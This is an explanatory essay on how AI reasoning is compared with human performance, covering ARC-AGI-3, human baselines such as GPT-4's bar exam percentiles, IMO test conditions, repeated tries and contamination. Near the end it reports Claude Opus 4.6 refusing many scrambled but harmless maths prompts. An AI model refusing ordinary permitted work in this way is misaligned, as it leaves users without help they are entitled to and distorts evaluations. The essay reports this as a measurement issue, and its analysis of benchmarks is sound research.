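Other harnesses are tailored to particular games. *ARC-AGI-3* describes one designed at Duke University with three of the public games in mind. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game and left it at 0% on another. The foundation keeps such harnesses off its official leaderboard because a high score may reflect the designers' understanding of the games rather than the model's. By contrast, OpenAI built the memory features in the Provider Adapter harness for general use.

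People also cost far less. ARC Prize paid them roughly $13 per game before bonuses, while Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 per game.

### Does choosing puzzles against AI bias the comparison?

As with First Proof, the choice of problems can decide whether people or AI systems score higher. If an AI system beats most people on 90 out of 100 kinds of reasoning puzzle, a test built from the other ten will still show people ahead. That result is correct for those ten kinds, but it doesn't mean that people reason better in general.

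Selection can also create a gap by chance. Suppose a model solves a random half of the puzzles in a large collection each time it tries them. If a test-maker keeps only the puzzles it got wrong, the model starts with a score of zero on the new test, even though it would solve about half of those puzzles if it tried again.

In the early ARC-AGI results from March 2026, models from four companies all scored 0.5% or less, so chance doesn't explain their failures. The foundation also had no need to pick out games that a particular model happened to fail. Its automated checks were against random play, and it aimed to reject levels that random key presses would solve more than once in 10,000 tries. However, it did use early trials with AI to guide the design.

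The foundation also tested 414 candidate games on people, about three times the number in the final set, and revised or dropped those that fewer than two people could complete. This makes people's scores higher than they would be on a random sample of games that designers could invent.

The foundation defends its approach by saying that it isn't trying to take a random sample. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the aim as measuring the "residual gap" between AI and human-level general intelligence, and acknowledges that this gap keeps changing. It makes sense to look for puzzles that people can learn and AI can't, because one such kind is enough to refute the claim that AI can learn anything a person can.

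This is a good defence of the benchmark, but the benchmark still isn't a fair test of whether AI is better than most people at reasoning in general. A fair test would use puzzles chosen without regard to who will do well on them. The low scores of early 2026 showed that AI had a serious weakness, but AI could still have been better than most people at many other kinds of reasoning.

The puzzles also don't show which ability AI models lack. In its paper on the third version, the foundation attributed the gap partly to poor exploration and planning. It argued that the interface was not the obstacle, since a model given the right handcrafted strategy could solve a game through it. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* argues instead that perception matters more than planning. People see a coloured picture, while the models in OpenAI's experiments got each frame as text. Those experiments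 also point to lost memory as a third cause, since restoring it tripled the model's score with no change to the model itself.

Other tests built on the same principle have become easier for AI. GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, consists of questions meant to be conceptually simple for people. In 2023, people scored 92% on it and GPT-4 with plugins scored 15%, according to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026). AI systems have since improved substantially. The paper still lists novel problems among the areas where people have a decisive advantage, but its evidence on ARC-AGI-2 stops at the end of 2025, before the best scores rose above the human average.

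ARC Prize does not consider Astra's results proof of general intelligence, noting that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. For its next benchmarks, it is considering how to test open-ended innovation and whether AI can improve itself. Most people would find such tests hard too, which may mean that puzzles easy for people but hard for AI are becoming difficult to find.

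## Which people should AI systems be compared with?

Comparisons so far have tested AI systems against members of the public in San Francisco, computer science students in London, teenagers from national mathematics teams, and mathematicians who set the questions. With the same score, a system can beat most people in one group and lose to most people in another.

### One score, three percentiles

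Suppose an AI system scores 75 out of 100 on a reasoning test, and three groups of people take the same test. Each group's scores follow a normal distribution. The system's percentile in a group depends on how many standard deviations its score lies above or below the group's mean:

*z* = (75 − mean) / standard deviation.

| Group | Mean | Standard deviation | *z* | Percentile | Possible headline |
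|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 50 | 15 | 1.67 | 95th | AI reasons better than 95% of adults |
| Graduates | 60 | 12 | 1.25 | 89th | AI beats nearly nine in ten graduates |
| Competition entrants | 80 | 8 | −0.63 | 27th | AI loses to almost three quarters of competitors |

All three headlines describe the same score accurately. In a normal distribution the mean is also the median, so the system is better than most adults if it scores above 50 and better than most entrants if it scores above 80. If it scores between 50 and 80, a headline could accurately call it better than most adults or worse than most entrants.

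The choice of group also affects how quickly AI seems to improve. If the next version of the system scores 85, its percentile rises from 27 to 73 among competition entrants, but only from 95 to 99 among all adults.

### GPT-4 and the bar exam

The best-known dispute of this kind concerns GPT-4, OpenAI's most capable model in early 2023. In its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI reported that the model scored 298 out of 400 on a simulated bar exam, the test law graduates in the United States take to become lawyers, and that this score was in the top 10% of test-takers. The exam tests law rather than mathematics, but the case is useful because another researcher later compared the same score with the scores of several other groups of test-takers.

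In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, Martínez (2024) could not find a source for the percentile OpenAI reported for GPT-4. The organisation that writes the exam does not publish percentiles. The closest match he found was a chart for the February 2019 Illinois exam, which put a score of 300 at the 90th percentile.

Most people who take the bar exam in February have already failed it in July. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 of the 710 candidates (60%) were repeating the exam. Repeaters are also less likely to pass. In Illinois in February 2023, 35% of them passed, compared with 62% of first-time candidates. GPT-4's score was at about the 68th percentile on the latest available Illinois chart for July.

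Even in July, about 23% of candidates nationally are retaking the exam, so Martínez also estimated how GPT-4 would rank among first-time candidates. He assumed that their scores were normally distributed with a mean of 287.6, and calculated the standard deviation from the pass mark and the share of first-time candidates who passed in New York. On these assumptions, GPT-4 was at the 62nd percentile.

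Finally, Martínez removed everyone who scored below 270, the most common pass mark. Of every 100 first-time candidates, about 31 fail and 69 pass. GPT-4 outscored 62 of the 100, including all 31 who failed, so it outscored only 31 of the 69 who passed. That is 45%. (The paper's abstract gives 48%, but its tables give 45%, which agrees with this calculation.)

| Compared with | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written part |
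|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates in Illinois | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates in Illinois | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

So GPT-4 did better than most candidates but slightly worse than most of those who qualified as lawyers. Its multiple-choice answers were much stronger than its essays. The table has no row for all adults, but GPT-4 would almost certainly have scored above the 99th percentile among them, because few adults have studied law.

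VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* reports that the researchers who first tested GPT-4 on the exam reject Martínez's conclusion. His figures for first-time candidates could be off by several points, because he had to assume the shape of the distribution and infer its spread. But the Illinois charts put a score of 300 at the 90th percentile in February and the 70th in July, and that difference does not depend on his assumptions.

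Martínez also questioned the score of 298 itself. He got nearly the same result when he repeated the multiple-choice section. But the people who marked GPT-4's essays had not trained as bar examiners, and they compared the essays with sample good answers instead of using the official marking guidelines. If their marks were too generous, GPT-4's percentile was lower than estimated in all four groups.

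OpenAI also reported percentiles for several mathematics tests, and they varied even more. GPT-4 scored at about the 89th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT and the 80th on the quantitative section of the GRE, a test for applicants to graduate school. On two American mathematics competitions for school students, it scored between the 45th and 66th percentiles (AMC 12) and between the 6th and 12th (AMC 10).

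Part of the difference comes from who takes each test. Students take the SAT to get into university, whatever subject they prefer, while students who enter competitions tend to be good at mathematics. The competition problems are also of a different kind and may have suited GPT-4 less well. In addition, OpenAI had to extrapolate the competition percentiles because the organisers had not yet published that year's figures.

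### The people behind well-known baselines

Reports about AI often give a single "human" score instead of a percentile, and that score can come from very different groups of people. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects from elementary mathematics to law. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced MATH, a set of 12,500 problems from school mathematics competitions. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* gives two human scores for GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, combines the human scores for 11 benchmarks, including these three, into one line on a chart.

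The table shows who the people were. A dash means that the source does not give the detail alongside the score.

| Baseline | People and their education | Number | Pay | Web access | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, ordinary people | Non-specialists from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks | – | – | – | 34.5% |
| MMLU, experts | Nobody took the test; the score is an estimate | None | None | None | 89.8% |
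| MATH | University students | 6 | – | – | 40% to 90% |
| GPQA, experts | People with doctorates | – | – | – | 65% |
| GPQA, non-experts | Skilled people from outside the subject | – | – | Yes | 34% |
| AI Index 2026 | Different people for each benchmark | – | – | – | Set at 100% |

The two MMLU baselines are 55 points apart. Each question has four possible answers, so random guessing would score 25%, and the Mechanical Turk workers did only slightly better. To estimate the expert score, Hendrycks and colleagues used the 95th percentile of human scores on the real exams that some of the questions came from, such as about 87% for the American medical licensing exam. Where they had no such figure, they made an educated guess.

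The expert score therefore combines a top medical candidate's knowledge of medicine with a top law candidate's knowledge of law, and so on for the other subjects. Probably no single person could get 89.8% on the whole test.

In 2020 the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 43.9%, which was higher than the Mechanical Turk workers' score but less than half that of the imagined experts. A writer could have cited the same paper to claim either that AI had overtaken ordinary people or that it was far below human level.

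The MATH baseline comes from testing only six people. Each had an hour to solve 20 problems and had to do the calculations by hand. A student who disliked mathematics solved 8 problems, and one with no strong feelings about it solved 13. Two who liked mathematics solved 14 and 15. A person who had taken part several times in the USA Mathematical Olympiad and another who had won three gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad each solved 18.

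"Human level" on MATH could therefore mean 40%, the group's average of 72%, or the gold medallist's 90%. These figures are also imprecise, because 20 problems are a small sample. Someone who solves 18 out of 20 could have a true success rate from about 68% to 99%.

None of the three figures measures how most adults would do. Hendrycks and colleagues say that most of the problems take more than straightforwardly applying what people learn at school, so the typical adult would probably score below 40%. If so, AI systems were better than most people at these problems well before they reached the gold medallist's score.

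Even the expert score on GPQA is uncertain. Artificial Analysis puts it at 65%, but Virtual Uncle, a blog, says that the AI Index puts it at 81.2%. The two figures may describe different sets of questions. A model that scored 75% would beat the experts only by the first figure. The best models now beat both figures, scoring 93% according to the same blog.

The AI Index chart doesn't show these choices. Stanford HAI divides the best model's score on each benchmark by what it calls the "established human baseline", so 100% always means human level. GPT-3's MMLU score in 2020 would be 127% of the human level if the baseline were the Mechanical Turk workers' score and 49% if it were the estimated score for experts. The chart also can't show how many people a model beats. A value of 105% means the model's score is 5% higher than the baseline, which may be the score of a typical person or an exceptional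 one.

### More people, but not always typical people

Some recent studies test hundreds of people and describe them in much more detail. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) recruited 424 adults through Prolific, a website where researchers pay people to take part in studies. The participants earned £15 an hour, answered about 18 questions each, and came from a pool of workers with experience of evaluating AI models. They could use the internet and AI tools as long as they didn't rely on AI alone, so a model that outscored them would have outscored people who may have had help from another model.

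Researchers also often leave out people who do badly or don't pay attention. For one of the language tasks in SuperGLUE, an older benchmark, only workers who first reached 65% accuracy could take part, according to *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* This makes sense for checking whether the questions have clear answers. But the resulting score describes people who are good at the task, so it is too high a standard for a claim about most people.

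*Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025) tests how well people and AI models learn the rules of small simulated worlds. Its 517 human participants came from Prolific. Twenty people tried each problem, and the researchers used the 80th percentile of their scores as the "human" score. They wanted to represent an average person who was making an effort, because many differences between participants seemed to come from effort rather than ability.

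This rule can produce a human score far above anyone's actual performance. Suppose the problems are marked right or wrong, and 5 of the 20 people who try each problem solve it. The 80th percentile on every problem is then a correct answer, so the "human" score is 100%, even though the average participant solves only a quarter of the problems. An AI system that solved half the problems would do better than the average participant but score far below the human baseline.

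Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, drew on measurement theory and earlier work on AI evaluation to write a checklist for designing, carrying out and reporting human baselines. They then used it to assess 115 baselines from evaluations of AI models. They concluded that existing methods are neither rigorous enough nor documented well enough to measure reliably how people and AI differ, although developers often claim that their models are "super-human". They also intend the checklist to guide researchers planning new baselines.

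*STREAM (ChemBio)*, the reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, is a good guide to which details about a human score matter. It asks developers to state how many people took part, what qualifications they had, how the developers recruited them and what resources they could use. If the human score is neither an average nor the same kind of measure as the AI score, developers should explain why. By these standards, the MATH baseline is small but reasonably well described, while the MMLU score for ordinary people comes with almost none of these details.

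### Four groups to choose from

Even if researchers reported more clearly which people a system beat, they would still have to decide which people to test. They have at least four reasonable choices.

**All living adults.** This is the most literal reading of "most people" and the right group for a claim about humanity as a whole. Its main drawback is that it is very hard to sample, because researchers would have to translate the test into many languages and find people who have no internet connection. Some researchers have instead tried to calibrate existing scores to the world population. The scores would also be hard to interpret. An adult who never went to secondary school may fail an algebra problem because nobody taught them the notation, even if they reason well.

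**Adults with an upper secondary education.** Burnell and colleagues propose comparing AI systems with a large, demographically representative sample of this group, which in the United States means people who finished high school. They want the sample to cover a wide range of human ability. They chose educated adults because they also want to know how AI systems will cope with real situations, which call for knowledge and skills that people usually develop fully only as adults and sharpen through formal education. They would give each system a percentile for each mental ability.

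This is a sensible compromise, but leaving out less educated adults can reverse the verdict. Suppose a system outscores 55% of all adults, and 20% of adults did not finish upper secondary school. If the system outscores everyone in that 20%, it outscores 35 of the other 80 in every hundred, or 44%. It is better than most adults but worse than most adults with an upper secondary education. In general, if it outscores a share *p* of all adults, and the excluded share *q* all score below it, its share among the rest is

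(*p* − *q*) / (1 − *q*).

Martínez made the same calculation when he removed the candidates who had failed the bar exam. If *q* is 20%, a system that outscores more than 60% of all adults also outscores most of the remaining adults, whatever the excluded adults score. The choice between the first two groups therefore matters only for systems fairly close to the median.

A representative sample also provides little information about exceptional people. A sample of 1,000 adults would include only about ten above the 99th percentile and probably no one who could win an IMO medal. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge this and say that a system at the 99th percentile on every ability would need further scrutiny.

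**People who have trained for the test**, such as first-time bar candidates and mathematics students, have already learned the notation and standard methods, so differences between them depend more on how well they use what they know. Comparing AI systems with this group also seems fairer to people, since AI models have been trained on vast amounts of text, including textbooks. But people who choose to train are usually already better at the subject, so an AI system that does worse than most mathematics students may still do better than most people would with the same training.

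A hospital or law firm that is considering an AI system needs to know how it compares with the experts who do the job now, not with the average adult. Likewise, anyone who wants to know whether AI can contribute to mathematical research needs to compare it with working mathematicians.

But experts are expensive to test, and it isn't always clear who counts as one. In Son and colleagues' contest, the best student teams beat researchers, most of whom had published mathematical research and so were experts by any ordinary definition.

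Real experts may also be less impressive than people imagine. *The human benchmark is typically unimpressive* (Collins 2024) discusses a study that compared ChatGPT's answers to medical questions with doctors' answers on Reddit. Evaluators rated 78% of ChatGPT's answers as good or very good, but only 22% of the doctors'. When Collins read the answers himself, he was struck by how curt the doctors were. One told a worried patient, "The answer simply is no." The doctors' answers averaged 52 words, compared with 211 for ChatGPT's.

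Collins argues that studies compare AI with real people, while debates about replacing people with AI tend to imagine an ideal expert. This is a good point, but the example also shows that the results depend heavily on where researchers find their experts. A doctor who answers strangers' questions in spare moments may write very differently from how they speak to patients in a clinic.

Only comparisons with the first two groups can directly support a claim about most people. Trained people and experts are too unusual, although their results can still provide indirect evidence.

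### Samples from rich countries

Whichever group researchers choose, the people they test usually come from a few rich countries. Psychologists call such samples WEIRD, short for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) describes a benchmark that repeats published psychology experiments with AI models in place of people. The original participants were university students in the United States, Britain, Canada and the Netherlands, except for one group of people in an American public park.

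Recruiting paid participants online widens the range of ages and occupations but doesn't remove the problem. The two Prolific studies described above required participants to speak English, and one also excluded people in Italy and Germany because some links in its questions didn't work there.

Whether AI systems do better than most people can depend on which country the people come from, as the gap in numeracy between Finland and Chile shows. Most countries outside the OECD did not take part in the OECD's survey of adults. Samples from rich countries probably overstate how well people worldwide do at school mathematics, because more adults in those countries have had a long education. It is less clear whether such samples overstate or understate how well people do at logic puzzles, because people with different backgrounds may interpret the instructions differently.

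A biased sample can still be informative if we know the direction of the bias. If graduates generally do better on a test than other adults, a system that beats most graduates must also beat most adults. In the invented example at the start, the system beat 89% of graduates, and that result alone shows that it beat at least 89% of adults. But the fact that most of the competition entrants beat the system doesn't show whether it could beat most adults.

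The same reasoning works in reverse for people who do worse than the typical adult. Online workers who rush through a test to earn more per hour may score lower than adults who try hard, so a system that beats most of these workers may not beat most people. Using a convenience sample as evidence about everyone else therefore requires some reason to think that its members did at least as well as the typical adult would.

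### Turning competition results into IQs

Very few people can match the best AI systems at mathematics, so a representative sample would probably include no such people. A 2026 attempt to get around this problem used mathematics competition results to estimate an IQ for AI.

*Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (2025) describes how American students advance through mathematics competitions. They start with the American Mathematics Competitions, and the best go on to the AIME, then the USA Mathematical Olympiad, and finally the IMO, where the top twelfth of contestants win gold medals.

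The IQ calculation divides the number of Americans who reach each rung in a typical year by the number of people in the country born in a single year, about 4.1 million. IQ scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so the resulting fraction can be converted to an IQ. For example, about 7,000 students a year qualify for the AIME, or roughly 1 person in 600. In a normal distribution, 1 person in 600 is at least 2.93 standard deviations above the mean, which corresponds to an IQ of about 144 (100 + 2.93 × 15).

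| Achievement | Americans per year | Rarity | IQ equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualifying for the AIME | about 7,000 | 1 in 600 | 144 |
| A place in the IMO team | 6 | 1 in 680,000 | 170 |
| An IMO gold medal | about 5 | 1 in 820,000 | 171 |
| A perfect score at the IMO | one every two years | 1 in 8 million | 177 |

Several AI systems reportedly got perfect scores on the 2026 IMO problems, so by this method their "mathematical IQ" is at least 177.

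The main flaw in the calculation is that it counts everyone who didn't reach a level as unable to reach it, even though most people never enter these competitions. Some students attend schools that don't offer them, and others would rather do something else. If ten times as many people could have qualified for the AIME with the same preparation, the rarity would be about 1 in 59 and the IQ equivalent would fall from 144 to 132. The same adjustment for a gold medal would lower the IQ equivalent from 171 to 163.

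The careers of research mathematicians show that this is a real problem. The Fields Medal is one of the highest honours in mathematics, and according to *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, 11 of the 34 people who have won it since 1990 had also won gold at the IMO. The IQ calculation would count the other 23 as less able at mathematics than teenage gold medallists.

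The figure for the IMO team also depends heavily on the size of the country, because each country can send at most six contestants. A country with 41,000 people in each age group, a hundredth of the American number, could also send six. A place in its team would correspond to an IQ of about 154, compared with 170 for the American team.

The highest figures also extend the IQ scale beyond the evidence for it. Test-makers typically set the scale by testing a few thousand people, far too few to show how someone who is 1 in 8 million would perform. And an IQ test contains many kinds of questions, whereas the IMO contains six mathematics problems.

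An IQ of 177 therefore doesn't meaningfully measure any AI system. But the same flaws would have to be enormous to cast doubt on the weaker claim that AI beats most people at competition mathematics. About 7,000 Americans in each age group qualify for the AIME. A system at that level would be worse than most Americans in an age group only if more than 2 million of them were capable of qualifying.

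## What conditions make a comparison between people and AI fair?

In 2025 Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro earned about 13 of 42 points in one trial on the six problems of that year's Mathematical Olympiad. Lin Yang, a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, says it earned 35 in another trial. Yang changed only the model's instructions and the software around it, without retraining it. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities* calls his claim plausible, though Epoch had not checked it in depth. If he is right, the change in conditions alone raised the model's score from below the bronze-medal mark to gold-medal level.

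### The same clock at the Olympiad

Experimental systems from OpenAI and Google also earned 35 points that summer, and OpenAI said its system had followed the contestants' rules. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* quotes the company's description of two sessions of four and a half hours, with no tools or internet. Neither company used the proof-checking language Lean, which would have counted as a tool, according to Willison (2025). Each system could submit only one solution per problem. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) treats the systems' reliability as the real achievement, because their proofs had no logical gaps, although the five problems they solved were unusually easy for an Olympiad.

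A company can run many copies of a model at once, so the model can do more work than a person in the same number of hours. Emily Riehl, a mathematician at Johns Hopkins University, makes this point in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*. Models often write several solutions, grade them and submit the best. She compares this to several students who work separately and hand in only the group's best answer, and she thinks contestants would also score higher if they could do that. Gregor Dolinar, the Olympiad's president, said the organisers could not validate the companies' methods, including how much computing power they used and whether people had helped.

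MathArena, a project that tests models on new competitions, gave publicly available models the same problems. For each problem, a model wrote 32 proofs and judged them in pairs in a knockout tournament, and human experts marked the winner (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025, *MathArena*). GPT-5 did best, with an average of 16 points (38%), three short of a bronze medal. One of the experts looked briefly at some of the discarded proofs and estimated that scores would have been below 10% without the tournament. That estimate is rough, and in MathArena's earlier tests the same method a little less than doubled models' scores.

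### Eight tries instead of one

If a system has a 30% chance of solving an item on each independent try, the chance that it fails eight times in a row is 0.7⁸, or about 6%. It therefore has about a 94% chance of solving the item at least once in eight tries.

A majority vote helps much less. If each answer is right with probability 0.6, a vote of three is right with probability of about 0.65, which is the chance that all three answers are right (0.6³ = 0.216) plus the chance that exactly two are (3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432).

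| Chance of being right in one try | At least one right in eight tries | Majority right in three tries |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 57% | 3% |
| 0.3 | 94% | 22% |
| 0.6 | 99.9% | 65% |
| 0.9 | almost 100% | 97% |

Voting, which takes the most common answer from several tries, lowers accuracy on two-choice questions that the system usually gets wrong. On open questions, the wrong answers may all differ, so a right answer that comes up only twice in five tries can still be the most common.

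These figures assume that the tries are independent. If a system scores 30% because it always solves the same three items in ten and never solves the others, it will still score 30% after eight tries.

"At least once" scores also depend on someone recognising the right answer. On a benchmark, the scorer does this with the answer key. A person in an exam has no such help, so comparing their single answer with a system's best of eight is unfair.

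People can choose the best of several answers if they have the time and can check them. Suppose someone can't decide whether the farmer whose 20 hens and goats have 56 legs has 6 goats or 8. They can count the legs, since 14 hens and 6 goats have 52, while 12 hens and 8 goats have 56. Proofs are harder to check, because the writer may believe the flawed step. Time is an even bigger obstacle. Olympiad contestants have 90 minutes per problem on average, so 32 full attempts at one problem would take 48 hours. The closest human equivalent of MathArena's procedure is a team of 32 people who work separately and then submit the proof they think is best.

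### Time and computing cost

Epoch AI argues that time limits are especially hard on people in mathematics competitions, because they have to spot the right approach quickly and carry it out correctly the first time. For example, one problem from the 2025 AIME, slightly reworded, is to rotate the parabola *y* = *x*² − 4 by 60° anticlockwise around the origin and find where the original and rotated curves meet in the lower right quarter of the graph.

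Models typically work out the equation of the rotated curve and combine it with the original, which leaves them to solve

3*x*⁴ + 2√3*x*³ − 25*x*² − 6√3*x* + 40 = 0.

A clever contestant notices that the parabola is symmetrical, so the rotated copy is also its mirror image in the line *y* = −√3*x*. Reflection doesn't move points on the mirror line, so the curves meet wherever the original parabola crosses it. The contestant then only has to solve *x*² + √3*x* − 4 = 0, which gives *x* ≈ 1.31.

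On harder problems, xAI's model Grok 4 used some long calculations that Epoch thinks a contestant probably couldn't finish in time. A person with unlimited time could do them. A strict time limit therefore tends to improve an AI system's rank, although Epoch does not measure by how much.

For models, the nearest equivalent of time is how much working they can write before answering. In the four-button game, high reasoning effort raised GPT-5's performance from clearly worse than people's to about the same. Millière and Rathkopf argue in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (2024) that when a model fails with little room for working, this is weak evidence that it lacks an ability, since it may succeed with more.

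Computing cost has no obvious human equivalent, but developers can at least report it. One GPT-5 run at all six Olympiad problems cost MathArena about $54. Grok 4 cost $132 and earned 5 points. On four competitions with short numerical answers, GPT-5 averaged 91.3% at a cost of $4.83 per competition, while Grok 4 Fast, a cheaper version of Grok 4, averaged 90.6% at $0.18. GPT-5 cost 27 times as much for a lead well within the margin of error, so a high cost does not by itself show that a system scored well because of the extra spending.

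### Calculators and code

When xAI launched Grok 4, it reported higher scores on the AIME and another school competition, the HMMT, when the model could run Python. Epoch, which xAI had paid to evaluate the model, objected that people are meant to solve these problems by hand. One 2025 AIME problem asks how many ordered triples of whole numbers from 1 to 729 have cubes that add to a multiple of 2,187. A short program can check all 387 million triples, but someone without a computer has to understand what remainders cubes leave when divided by powers of three, which is what the problem is meant to test.

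Letting models run code is reasonable for Project Euler, an online collection of mathematical problems that people also solve by writing programs. Balunovic and colleagues allowed up to 20 runs per problem, and GPT-5 solved 55%.

A tool makes a comparison unfair when it does the work that the test is supposed to measure. Burnell and colleagues give an example from outside mathematics. If a system can search the internet during a test of memory for historical events, the test measures how well the system searches.

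### Instructions, practice and effort

People usually get instructions and some practice before an experiment, and testing a model without them can reverse the result. Millière and Rathkopf describe a case with sentences such as *the keys that the man near the doors holds are rusty*, where "are" has to agree with "keys" despite the words in between. In 2022, Lakretz and colleagues found that people handled difficult sentences of this kind better than language models did. But the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models saw only the test sentences.

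When Lampinen repeated the test with a few worked examples in the models' prompts, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with more layers than any the people had been given.

A test can be unfair even when neither people nor models are given examples. In *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* (2023), each person answered only one question, so nobody could learn from earlier ones. Models largely matched people when given examples but did worse without them. People have taken many tests and can usually guess what kind of answer is expected, while the text given to a model may have several reasonable continuations. The paper recommends testing with examples, but says the results without them still matter because other studies also show models failing to follow instructions.

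Unclear instructions explained only part of Grok 4's poor result on the 2025 Olympiad. At first it scored 12%, often giving only a final answer with no proof. When MathArena ran it again with a short prompt that xAI had used in training, it scored 21%. Even then, its best mark on any single solution was 3 out of 7.

Motivation affects people's scores more than those of AI systems. In earlier experiments, money raised American students' scores on a long school test but made little difference on short puzzles.

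A long exam can make models less accurate. Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, put several unrelated AIME problems into one prompt and scored only the last. All the open-weight models they tested did worse on a problem that came last than on one given alone, apparently because their work on the earlier problems interfered. The best commercial models lost less accuracy. People answer a whole exam in one sitting, whereas many benchmarks give a model each item separately, which avoids this interference.

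### Performance and competence

Psychologists distinguish between competence (what someone knows or can do in principle) and performance (what they do on a given occasion). A fluent English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" knows the right word but has made a slip. Firestone (2020) argues in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* that researchers should apply the same distinction to machines.

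He takes his examples from research on infants and animals. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they also stare longer at an object that seems to float than at one resting on a surface. So they apparently expect things to fall, and drop toys because they have poor control of their hands. Chimpanzees can't speak English, perhaps only because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore tried to teach sign language to a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky. Nim learned some words but never the grammar, which is much better evidence that chimpanzees lack the ability to learn a language.

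Firestone calls comparisons that account for such obstacles "species-fair", and suggests three ways to make them. Researchers can put human limits on the machine, put the machine's limits on people, or give each a version of the task that suits it. With ARC-AGI's grid puzzles, for example, they could show people the rows of numbers that models receive, or show people coloured grids and give models text.

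Millière and Rathkopf complain that AI researchers apply the distinction in only one direction. They readily suspect that a model succeeded through memory or a shortcut, but rarely ask whether something irrelevant caused it to fail. Comparisons can also give people too much credit. Buckner coined the term "anthropofabulation" in 2013 for judging other minds against an inflated picture of human ability, and *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* applies it to AI.

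A dispute about letter puzzles shows how hard it can be to decide what caused a failure. In these puzzles, if ABC changes to ABE, then MNO should change to MNQ, because the last letter moves two places along the alphabet. Webb and colleagues found in 2023 that models could match or beat the average person at such puzzles. Lewis and Mitchell then scrambled the order of the alphabet, found that models did worse, and concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the new version required counting positions in an unfamiliar list, which the models could not do reliably without running code. People have to count too, but they can look back at the scrambled alphabet.

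This kind of defence can be used to excuse any failure, so an obstacle should count only if removing it improves the score and coping with it is not part of the ability being tested. The missing examples in Lampinen's study meet both conditions. Losing track in the Tower of Hanoi probably doesn't meet the second, because long arguments require keeping one's place. People should get the same allowance. Many more of them solved the cancer-scan problem when they were given counts instead of percentages.

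### Items the system has seen before

Contamination means that a model's training data included the test items or their solutions, so the model may recall answers instead of working them out. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) also describes a milder form, in which the model has trained on many similar items. A model that has seen three school word problems may have to reason through a fourth, but after 10,000 it may only need to complete a familiar pattern. Seeing the exam itself in advance is clearly unfair, but training on similar items is hard to call unfair, because human contestants do something similar when they practise on past papers.

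The simplest test for contamination is to give models new problems. Balunovic and colleagues compared models' scores on the 2024 AIME, which had been online for a year, with their scores on the new 2025 exam. They used contestants' results to allow for differences in difficulty, so a model that matched the top 1% of contestants in 2025 was expected to match the top 1% in 2024. Most models scored 10 to 20 percentage points higher on the 2024 exam than expected, and one, QwQ-Preview-32B, scored nearly 60 points higher. The gap was much smaller for the HMMT, a less prominent competition. Even the 2025 AIME wasn't completely new, since eight of its 30 problems were already online in a similar form.

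Models have continued to do well on new competitions. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a later account of MathArena, reports that GPT-5.5 scored 98% on the USA Mathematical Olympiad held in March 2026. The model is unlikely to have reached this score by recalling old problems, because the new ones require full proofs.

A model is less likely to have seen private test questions, but outsiders can't check the results, and the test's owner may give some companies more access than others. Burnell and colleagues therefore want independent auditors to examine the tasks and the scores.

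**Altered items** test whether a model can still solve a familiar problem after it has been changed. *GSM-Symbolic*, an early example from 2024, replaced GSM8K's fixed problems with many variants. Golikov and colleagues scrambled the text of AIME problems in 13 ways, such as reversing the order of the words or writing them in a zigzag, but kept the numbers and answers. They told the models how to undo each change. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost little accuracy, while open-weight models lost up to 54% on average.

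Those losses do not prove that the open-weight models had memorised the problems. Unscrambling the text is extra work, and the researchers marked an answer wrong if the model reached its length limit before finishing. Claude Opus 4.6 refused to answer many of the scrambled prompts, which lowered its score without showing that it couldn't do the mathematics.

The most direct evidence comes from models that recite the test. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) examined four base models, which lack the later training that teaches models to follow instructions. Researchers gave each model a few solved items and a new one, then let it keep writing after it had answered. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, went on to write other items from the same test, with answers, that were not in its prompt. One included a spelling mistake from the original. The model reproduced 80% of GSM8K's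 test items this way, but none from MATH-500, a set of harder competition problems. The other three models reproduced about 5% of GSM8K or less.

The researchers then recalculated the scores, counting every reproduced item as wrong. ERNIE's GSM8K score fell from 91% to 17%. Most of this drop came from the new rule itself, which capped the possible score at 19.9%, the share of items that the model had not reproduced. ERNIE got 17.2 of those 19.9 points, so it solved about 86% of the items it had not reproduced, compared with 92% of those it had. The leak may therefore have raised its score by only about five points, though the effect could be larger if the model had also memorised items that it didn't reproduce.

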